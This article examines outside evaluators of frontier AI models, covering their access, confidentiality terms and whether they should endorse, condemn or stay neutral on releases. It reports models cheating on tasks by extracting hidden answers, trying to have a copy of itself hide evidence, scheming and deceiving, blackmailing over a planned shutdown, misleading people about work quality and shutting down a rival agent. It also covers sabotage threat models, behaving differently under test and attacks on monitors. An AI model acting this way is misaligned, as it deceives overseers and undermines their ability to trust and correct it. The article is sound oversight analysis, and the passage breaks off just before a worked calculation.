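# Should third-party AI evaluators endorse, condemn or stay neutral? Independence, silence and access to developers

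## Who evaluates AI systems from outside the companies?

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test AI systems built by others or check the developers' safety claims. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, from developers such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). An evaluator might test whether a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people who give it instructions. Developers also run such tests themselves and report them in a system card, a document released with a new model that also describes its safety measures.

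Outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to give an opinion on a model before its release, because nobody else has the model. This dependence has led to a dispute about how openly evaluators should speak. An evaluator that finds a model dangerous could say publicly that the company should not release it, or it could publish its measurements and let others judge. If it opposes the release publicly, the developer may not invite it back. Publishing only the measurements helps it keep access, but may leave the public with little idea whether to worry.

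### Nonprofits, government institutes and firms

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems from outside the companies that develop them, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (autumn 2026). Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on outside verification of AI companies.

Several prominent outside evaluators are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) started as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Its website says it studies AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, for instance with a virology exam. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly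 works against what its developers intend. Someone from Transluce, another research nonprofit, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group with a voluntary standard for outside testing.

Governments have set up evaluators too. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building a testing team since November 2023. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In November 2024 the two institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. When the testers tried jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions,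 it also gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented. State bodies can bring national security expertise to such tests, which nonprofits mostly cannot. But they have had no right to access companies' models, and the American institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Commercial firms make up the rest. Irregular, a security company, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic was still working out what these evaluators could see and how they would report their findings.

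### From invitation to publication

Outside evaluations normally begin at the developer's request, and developers don't have to ask for one. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers bring in outside evaluators, according to NPR. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a *Financial Times* story with unnamed sources, cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). An evaluator without an invitation can still test the public version, but that is too late to affect the decision to release. METR has done this, though not often. Of the fifteen evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the other three all concerned Chinese models from DeepSeek and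 Qwen.

Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements in an appendix. The evaluator may publish research from its work if the use is non-commercial, the text reveals no confidential information, and OpenAI has approved it in writing beforehand. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself, so an evaluator would apparently need permission even to describe what it had agreed to. One excerpt makes two exceptions. Confidentiality lapses after two years for anything that is not a trade secret, and it does not cover non-commercial research on a publicly available version. Neither exception helps an evaluator who wants to warn people promptly about an unreleased model.

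Even within METR, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with and on what timetable, and they use codenames, according to METR's (2026) account of its confidentiality rules. If a developer calls off a test at this stage, few people at METR will know that it was planned.

Then the developer opens up the model, to the extent it chooses. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort this access into three levels:

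- With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.
- White-box access is full access, including the freedom to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further for a particular purpose.

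Evaluators often get only black-box access. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". This protects trade secrets, and Charnock and colleagues accept that leaks are a real but unlikely risk. They also argue that limited access produces false negatives, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous capability.

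Developers can also limit how much time evaluators get. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. NPR found that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cut down its plans to fit, and ended up with four. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. The time available determines which tests are possible. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and give low confidence in the result. The most thorough tests can take several weeks, so a developer that allows only one week rules them out. These tests use full teams of experts to try to draw out harmful behaviour, and sometimes include trials with human volunteers.

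Outside evaluators run their own tests, but the results are rarely clear without interpretation. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on many tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that held the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so the independent assessment relied in part on the developer's own data.

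Some outside assessors review a company's tests without running any themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it ran costly experiments to see how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, and asked outside assessors to review the methods. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

The evaluator sends its findings to the developer privately, and the developer comments. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving them. A developer could ask for cuts at this stage or delay publication until after the launch. The public may then see a full report on the evaluator's website, a short summary, or a passage in the system card. The developer writes the system card, which can give few details of how the evaluator got its results. The public may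 also see nothing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint risk assessment, METR offered participating developers a silent exit, the right to leave without anyone telling the public.

### Why an evaluation is not an audit

Newspapers and companies sometimes call all this auditing. An audit is an examination against stated criteria, with agreed access and a duty to report the result. For example, a financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules and must sign an opinion that shareholders can read.

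In 2024 METR publicly denied that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, done in 2023, had been an audit, as people had assumed. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to share its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform the decision to release. METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which was better at some relevant skills than the versions they tested.

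Access has since improved considerably. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It received the unredacted report, an unredacted internal critique by Anthropic staff, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that Claude Opus 4 fell short of a capability threshold. In June 2026, METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought, and information about internal incidents. The work also covers more subjects now. METR staff have spent weeks at a time attacking the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and have published their findings.

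Evaluators' power to publish has changed less. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had given a similar warning two years earlier about far shallower work.

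Even an evaluator with every document and full freedom to publish would lack stated criteria to apply, equivalent to accounting rules. UK AISI considers the science too young for evaluations to certify with confidence that a system is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test settings.

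### What an evaluator can say, and from what position

An evaluator endorses a release, or the safety case for it, by publicly stating that it is acceptable, and condemns it by publicly stating that it is not. A safety case is the developer's argument, with evidence, that the risk is low enough. In March 2026 METR (2026) endorsed part of Anthropic's case, agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but recommended deeper investigation of whether the model behaves differently when it notices a test. Two months later METR (2026) condemned another part, on the danger of the same model or a weaker one automating AI research. Its original review found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Calling an argument inadequate is milder than calling a model dangerous, and METR did not judge Anthropic as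 a company in either review.

Neutrality here means a policy of reporting findings without saying whether a system should be released. For example, a neutral evaluator might publish a model's alarming score on a set of hacking tasks but give no opinion on the launch.

An evaluator is independent when the party it examines has no ties to it or power over it that could change the findings. METR was independent in this sense when it tested DeepSeek-V3 without the company's involvement, because DeepSeek could not edit the report and had granted no access that it could withdraw. Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. For example, an evaluator might leave out one awkward result to keep a good working relationship with a developer, then another, until its reports contain little that a developer would mind. This can happen without anyone ordering it, even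 under a contract that looks exemplary.

### The promises of autumn 2026

Outside evaluation became urgent after several incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not intended. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Developers offered outside scrutiny as part of the remedy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", meaning that developers could not approve, change or block them. OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later, and at the end of the month both companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

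Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies were worried about their trade secrets, which can overlap with the facts an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Anthropic responded that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

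Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that, by 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees access to its offices and internal systems. Anthropic said it could not veto their findings, though it could require narrowly defined redactions. SecureBio, which was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, still needed the company's approval to publish. Two outside assessments of the same developer may therefore differ in whether the developer could have blocked their publication.

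OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of embedded work by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thought the four were well chosen but their access fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

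## What do evaluators say about whether a model should be released?

Evaluators seldom say publicly whether a developer should release a model. They usually comment on something narrower, such as a test score or the quality of the developer's argument. Their public statements can take five forms:

- With measurements only, the evaluator publishes its test results and leaves readers to decide what they mean. The scores that the British and American institutes gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet on cyber tasks come close to this.
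- With a conclusion about one risk, the evaluator says what the results mean for a particular danger, for example that a model cannot yet automate AI research.
- With a verdict on the safety case, the evaluator accepts or rejects the developer's case, as METR does in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.
- With advice on release, the evaluator tells the developer to go ahead or to hold back.
- With a refusal to assess, the evaluator gives no formal opinion, even if it has already started testing.

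### Test results and conclusions about a single risk

Few evaluators publish only numbers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of publicly available models. Its title is already an interpretation of the results, though it is about a general trend rather than any one company's decision to release a model.

UK AISI has explained why it doesn't use its test results to certify systems as safe. In a post from before its 2025 name change, it said that automated tests don't mirror real use, so nobody should make strong claims based on them alone. It also doubted that its testers could find everything a model can do. A determined attacker might get more out of the same model by training it further or giving it better tools. This doubt is a stronger objection to calling a system safe than to calling one dangerous,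 because a tester who has seen a model do something harmful knows that it can.

The institute also lacked an agreed standard to test against. It thought release decisions should ideally depend on thresholds set in advance, meaning levels of capability or risk that would probably lead to unacceptable outcomes unless the developer took precautions. It had begun work on such thresholds and believed governments should have a significant role in setting them. In the meantime, it described evaluations as a tool for the people who decide whether a system's safeguards are sufficient, which implies that the institute informs that decision but doesn't make it.

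METR went beyond measurement in its June 2026 summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. METR reached both conclusions even though its time-horizon figures were unreliable.

METR focused more on what the model could do than on its alignment, which is whether it behaves as its developer intends. This was because METR thought that limited abilities were the main thing keeping today's models from causing a catastrophe. But METR had seen the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI had told it about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

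METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, because this suggested the company would probably notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. METR would worry more if future models appeared much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought ordinary tests before release could not rule that out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

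METR gave no opinion on whether OpenAI should release GPT-5.6 Sol. Its conclusion about the threshold covered only one danger, so it does not amount to approval of the release. METR did not say, for instance, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

In September 2026, METR asked two narrower questions about Claude Opus 5.5: whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it (METR, 2026). METR had ten business days of access and tested the model on five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested how well the model judged conceptual arguments.

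METR called its evaluation of Opus 5.5 preliminary and said it had not tried to check whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its own policies, or to assess the model's alignment. In June, by contrast, it had said that OpenAI's model was below a threshold. Neither of METR's questions about Opus 5.5 concerned whether Anthropic should release it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes METR's summary, which METR drafted, Anthropic could edit, and METR approved in its final form. In the executive summary, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace Anthropic's researchers. The company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic described the external test results as consistent with this.

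Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), also named METR and another firm, Frontier Design, as outside evaluators that had tested the model before release. The next sentence said that Opus 5.5 had done better than any previous model on Anthropic's own main alignment test. Both statements may be true, but a reader who saw them together could easily assume that METR had evaluated alignment too.

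### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has given broader opinions when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. In these reviews, METR considers whether Anthropic has given enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees with each major claim. It labels a problem "critical" only if the problem makes METR disagree significantly with the report's main conclusion.

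METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) was largely favourable. Anthropic had considered nine ways in which Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work and so contribute to a later catastrophe. These included planting weaknesses in computer code and corrupting the training data of its successors. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while carrying them out, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

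METR agreed that the risk was low on all nine counts. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on the reasoning the model wrote out, and METR thought Opus 4 could in theory reach some harmful decisions "instinctively", without writing anything suspicious. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion, but METR considered it unlikely and did not think a model of such limited ability would pose a significant risk even if it did reach decisions this way.

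Anthropic improved its report during METR's review. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The published verdict therefore applies to an argument that METR had helped to strengthen. METR took many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

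The next review covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, published on 11 February 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic had promised such reports for future models because it expected those models to come close to its threshold for doing AI research autonomously. In March, METR (2026) endorsed the company's "very low" rating but found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

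METR had two main doubts about the alignment tests. Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised it was being tested. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour that was found in other ways, and METR suspected there was more. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic could not have had those weeks of evidence when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement in March is a poor guide to what METR would have said if asked beforehand. Anthropic revised its report in response to the review and sent the new version to METR on 3 March. METR reviewed that version too, but recommended that readers use its review of the original.

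In February, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explained why METR found Anthropic's case for this claim inadequate.

Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer the survey offered was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%, though the difference matters a great deal in an argument that a risk is very low.

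Anthropic reported that none of the 16 survey participants believed the model had met the threshold, but five of them had given a different answer before Anthropic contacted them. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought employees might feel pressure to give a more reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think this pressure had been strong. METR was also sceptical of surveys like this, because its own experiments had shown that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

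METR also raised an objection that did not depend on the survey. Anthropic had argued that its models could not fully automate AI research, but METR pointed out that they might accelerate it dangerously without fully automating it. Progress could become much faster if AI systems ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose only the overall direction.

METR sent Anthropic its review before publication, then wrote an updated version that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR dropped one significant issue and one minor one, including its complaint about how Anthropic had reported the survey result, but kept its main verdict. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

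### Rejecting an argument without calling a model unsafe

In May, METR rejected Anthropic's argument but agreed with the conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR relied on its own test results and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it substantially automating any dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

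A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose a builder declares a bridge safe because 16 colleagues think it is. An engineer can reject that reasoning, test the bridge with heavy lorries, and find it sound. The flaw in the builder's reasoning still matters, because the next bridge may be unsafe. The same concern applies to AI models. METR's May review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic already had a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

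If a developer must show that its model is safe before releasing it, an inadequate safety case is enough reason to wait, even if the model later turns out to be harmless, but if critics must show that the model is dangerous, an inadequate safety case doesn't settle whether to release it. METR did not say which of these rules Anthropic should follow, and by May the model had already been out for three months.

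In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi gave the kind of opinion that METR had avoided. He thought Anthropic had been right to release the model, but that its process for making such decisions was breaking down and might well lead to the wrong decision on a later model. As a commentator, he had no access to lose and was free to judge both the release and the process.

### The autumn 2026 reviews

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, it covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In tests, Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and tried to get round restrictions. When several agents competed in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival.

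METR reviewed the section on misalignment first, on 20 October. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised METR's verdict as questioning Anthropic's methods but agreeing that the risk was low. The March verdict was much the same, except that Anthropic and METR both then rated the risk "very low" rather than "low".

The review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November, along with a separate report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR was now criticising the company's description of the facts as too reassuring, whereas in May it had complained that Anthropic's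 evidence was too weak to support its conclusion.

METR relied mainly on benchmark scores, including some for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quoted METR's estimate that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. However, METR had explained in May why it distrusted such reports, and the overall pace had only about doubled.

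These findings came close to a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and invited METR to examine the claim.

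METR's figures don't clearly show whether Anthropic was wrong. METR's best estimate for October was a twofold speed-up, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It also attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI, and the figure for August may have been lower. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She said that, on her own interpretation of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

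In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of the conclusions in METR's report matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but thought it hard to say by how much. Anthropic had redacted a great deal, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

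The November findings also raise a problem with judging releases. Anthropic's staff were already using the models that METR considered most important, which were not available to the public. If those models were dangerously accelerating AI research, withholding them from the public would not have stopped it. METR had made a similar point in a January 2025 post, listed among its *Updates*, arguing that testing before public release was not an adequate way to manage AI risks.

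### Advice against release and a refusal to assess

In May 2025, Apollo Research reportedly advised Anthropic not to release an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 (a version saved before training was complete), either publicly or for use inside the company. Apollo had found that the snapshot schemed and deceived at high rates in tests where deception would help it achieve a goal.

Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. It attributed much of the behaviour to the snapshot being too willing to follow harmful instructions, and said it had largely fixed this. It then released a later version of Opus 4. Apollo's advice concerned a version that Anthropic never released, so the company did not exactly overrule it. But readers had to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of what had changed between the two versions.

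In February 2026, Apollo reportedly declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic released the model that month. METR had a similar concern about tests of the same model, but still agreed in March that the risk was very low, partly because it could take into account what had happened since the release.

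## Should an evaluator endorse, condemn or stay neutral?

Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 and later refused to assess Opus 4.6, which is more than most evaluators are willing to do. People in the field hold roughly four positions on how far an evaluator should go: report only facts, judge the risk but not the release, give a verdict against criteria fixed beforehand, or speak out and, if necessary, refuse to take part.

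### Four positions

METR ran a trial in which experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. In later notes on scientific communication, METR (2025) considered reporting only facts. Publishing bare data makes it harder for researchers to distort a result to fit their own views. But METR expected hurried readers to misunderstand bare data, and thought that without a short summary from METR, people who knew less about the trial would write their own. It put the slowdown in the title of its main chart, with as many qualifications as would fit. UK AISI, which leaves release decisions to others, is closer to the facts-only position.

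METR assesses the risks of AI systems but doesn't judge whether they should be released. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in an online discussion in 2026 that METR tries to keep answering how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and to be "boring and neutral and straightforward", aiming to explain rather than persuade. Saying how dangerous a system is goes well beyond reporting data, so METR is neutral only about what people should do in response. Barnes thought politicians might at some point become much more willing to act on AI, and wanted METR to help them respond sensibly when they did. That might be harder for an organisation that had spent the intervening years campaigning.

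METR does take positions on how developers in general should behave. After the Hugging Face attack, it urged companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

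With fixed criteria, somebody decides in advance which results are unacceptable and what must happen if they occur. For example, if a model helps novices make a biological weapon, a government might require the developer to withhold the model until its safeguards pass a specified test. The evaluator only applies the rule, so it can fail a model without campaigning against it, as a garage can fail a car with worn brakes. In its published account of how its work would reduce risk, Apollo assumed that the law would require independent audits, and action when the results were worrying.

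Many people in AI safety put their hopes in such "if-then commitments" around 2023. In the 2026 discussion, a critic of METR's approach said they were dead, because hardly any company or government had made them and the few companies that had tried something similar regretted it. Another participant agreed that some of the original hopes looked untenable, but thought campaigns for an immediate slowdown had attracted even less political support.

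An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, argued in a forum post that evaluations do more harm than good. In the adviser's view, they only make sense under laws against dangerous systems, and they draw people away from campaigning for such laws. The adviser thinks people who now test models should stop and instead warn politicians and the public directly about the risk of extinction. An evaluator can also refuse a particular test without leaving the field. SecureBio, for instance, could have declined to test GPT-6 Astra when it had less than a week to do so, and publicly explained why.

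An evaluator can combine these positions. For example, it could stay neutral about most releases but promise to object if a model crosses a particular threshold.

### The case for neutrality

Neutrality helps an evaluator keep its access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews their models, and Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides established a working relationship. SecureBio is in this position. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving it more access and stronger publication rights after its current review. SecureBio therefore has a reason not to upset the company during that review, even if nobody at Anthropic intends to reward politeness.

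Critics sometimes keep their access, though. Apollo was testing Claude Opus 4.6 nine months after its advice about an early version of Opus 4 became public, and METR received employee-level access to Anthropic five months after calling the company's argument inadequate. Developers that have publicly promised outside scrutiny would also find it awkward to drop an evaluator for criticising them. But neither Apollo nor METR had publicly opposed the release of a finished model, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to an evaluator that did.

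Neutrality may also help an evaluator win trust from people who disagree about AI. Tests for scheming drew criticism in 2025 because they looked designed to persuade. In one study, Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most news coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly to get it. The study's lead author said he wanted to educate people with as shocking a demonstration as possible. UK AISI then criticised much of the research on scheming as anecdotal and poorly controlled, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, claimed this criticism showed that the tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines".

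METR says it avoids tests that it considers meaningless but likely to provoke strong emotions. It also published a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down, even though many of its researchers believed AI was advancing quickly and worried that humanity was unprepared. Sceptics have more reason to believe METR's alarming results because it also published one that pointed the other way.

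However, careful wording doesn't guarantee trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics had singled out individuals at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long taken an interest in AI risk. METR said it took no funding from frontier developers. The critics objected to METR's people rather than its reports, so neutral reports could not satisfy them. METR would probably have been easier to criticize, though, if it had spent years demanding that companies withhold models.

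A participant in the forum debate questioned whether neutral information serves the people who receive it. Suppose an evaluator truthfully tells a politician that today's model can't cause a catastrophe, and she stops paying attention. A few years later, she may wish somebody had pushed her to take AI more seriously. The participant admitted that this was not a sound way to decide what to tell people. METR gave a good reason for caution in its notes. Choosing which findings to emphasise relies on the researchers being right about AI, and if they overestimate what it can do, their selection will mislead everyone who trusts them.

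Evaluators also rarely test enough to judge a whole release. SecureBio's biology tests, for example, give it no basis for an opinion on hacking. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as evaluators move from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together. Conrad Stosz of Transluce added that it matters what people use a model for and who has access to it. A release decision also depends on the model's benefits, which safety evaluators don't usually measure, and on whether equally dangerous models are already available.

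Like UK AISI's doubts about its own tests, these limits count more against endorsing a release than against condemning one. If a model gives novices workable instructions for making a pathogen, an evaluator can know that something must change before release without seeing the hacking results. The evaluator would still have to consider the model's safeguards and whether novices could get the instructions elsewhere, but a specialist in biology can investigate both.

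### The case against neutrality

A developer gains legitimacy by naming an outside evaluator, even if the evaluator endorsed nothing. The ControlAI adviser complained that evaluators proudly list developers as partners on their websites and in effect help publicize them. Anthropic's mention of METR in its announcement of Claude Opus 5.5 could lend the company such legitimacy. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) made a related objection to a plan for government reviews that would not necessarily block a release. She argued that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight.

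People thought METR would warn them about anything really concerning, which is partly why it published a statement in 2024 denying that it had carried out audits. But a correction on METR's website doesn't reach everyone who reads a launch announcement. An evaluator could instead insist that any developer using its name also state, alongside it, what the evaluator did not assess. Refusing to take part would prevent the developer from using the name at all, but the public would then lose the findings. Without access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could not have shown in November that the company had understated how fast its research was accelerating.

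Readers may also take the absence of an objection for approval. METR gave its chart an explicit message because it expected people who saw a bare title to supply their own. Likewise, if an evaluation gives no opinion on the release and the company releases the model the next day, readers will probably guess that the evaluator didn't mind. The ControlAI adviser believes people also misread evaluators' silence about extinction as confirmation that the situation isn't urgent.

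An evaluator can reduce this problem by never giving an opinion on releases and saying so at the top of every report. If it is silent about harmless and dangerous models alike, readers can't infer from its silence which kind a model is. This only works without exceptions, because once an evaluator has opposed one release, readers can reasonably assume that it would have opposed others it considered equally dangerous.

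Neutrality also tends to favour whatever happens by default. At the moment, a developer can usually release a model unless somebody stops it, so an evaluator that takes no position lets the release go ahead. The ControlAI adviser thinks the burden of proof should be reversed, so that companies have to show their work won't cause human extinction. But evaluators didn't create this default. As another participant pointed out, people who want a new technology regulated generally have to persuade legislators first. If the law required an evaluator's approval before release, an evaluator that stayed neutral would keep the model off the market.

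The last objection is that access has little value if it never leads to a warning. The ControlAI adviser knew of no external evaluation that had led anyone to block, postpone or restrict a model before its release. But evaluators can influence developers without public warnings. Anthropic strengthened its sabotage report during METR's review, and OpenAI adopted some of the outside recommendations on its gpt-oss experiments. Evaluators' defenders in the forum debate added that lawmakers can more easily require evaluation if competent evaluators already exist. One cited American drug regulation, in which the government built up its powers over decades before a 1962 law required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked.

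Most of these benefits depend on the developer being willing to fix the problems the evaluator finds. The public most needs a warning when the developer is unwilling, and by then private advice has already failed.

### Weighing a warning against future access

How much an evaluator should risk to give a warning depends partly on probabilities that nobody knows. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show what the decision depends on.

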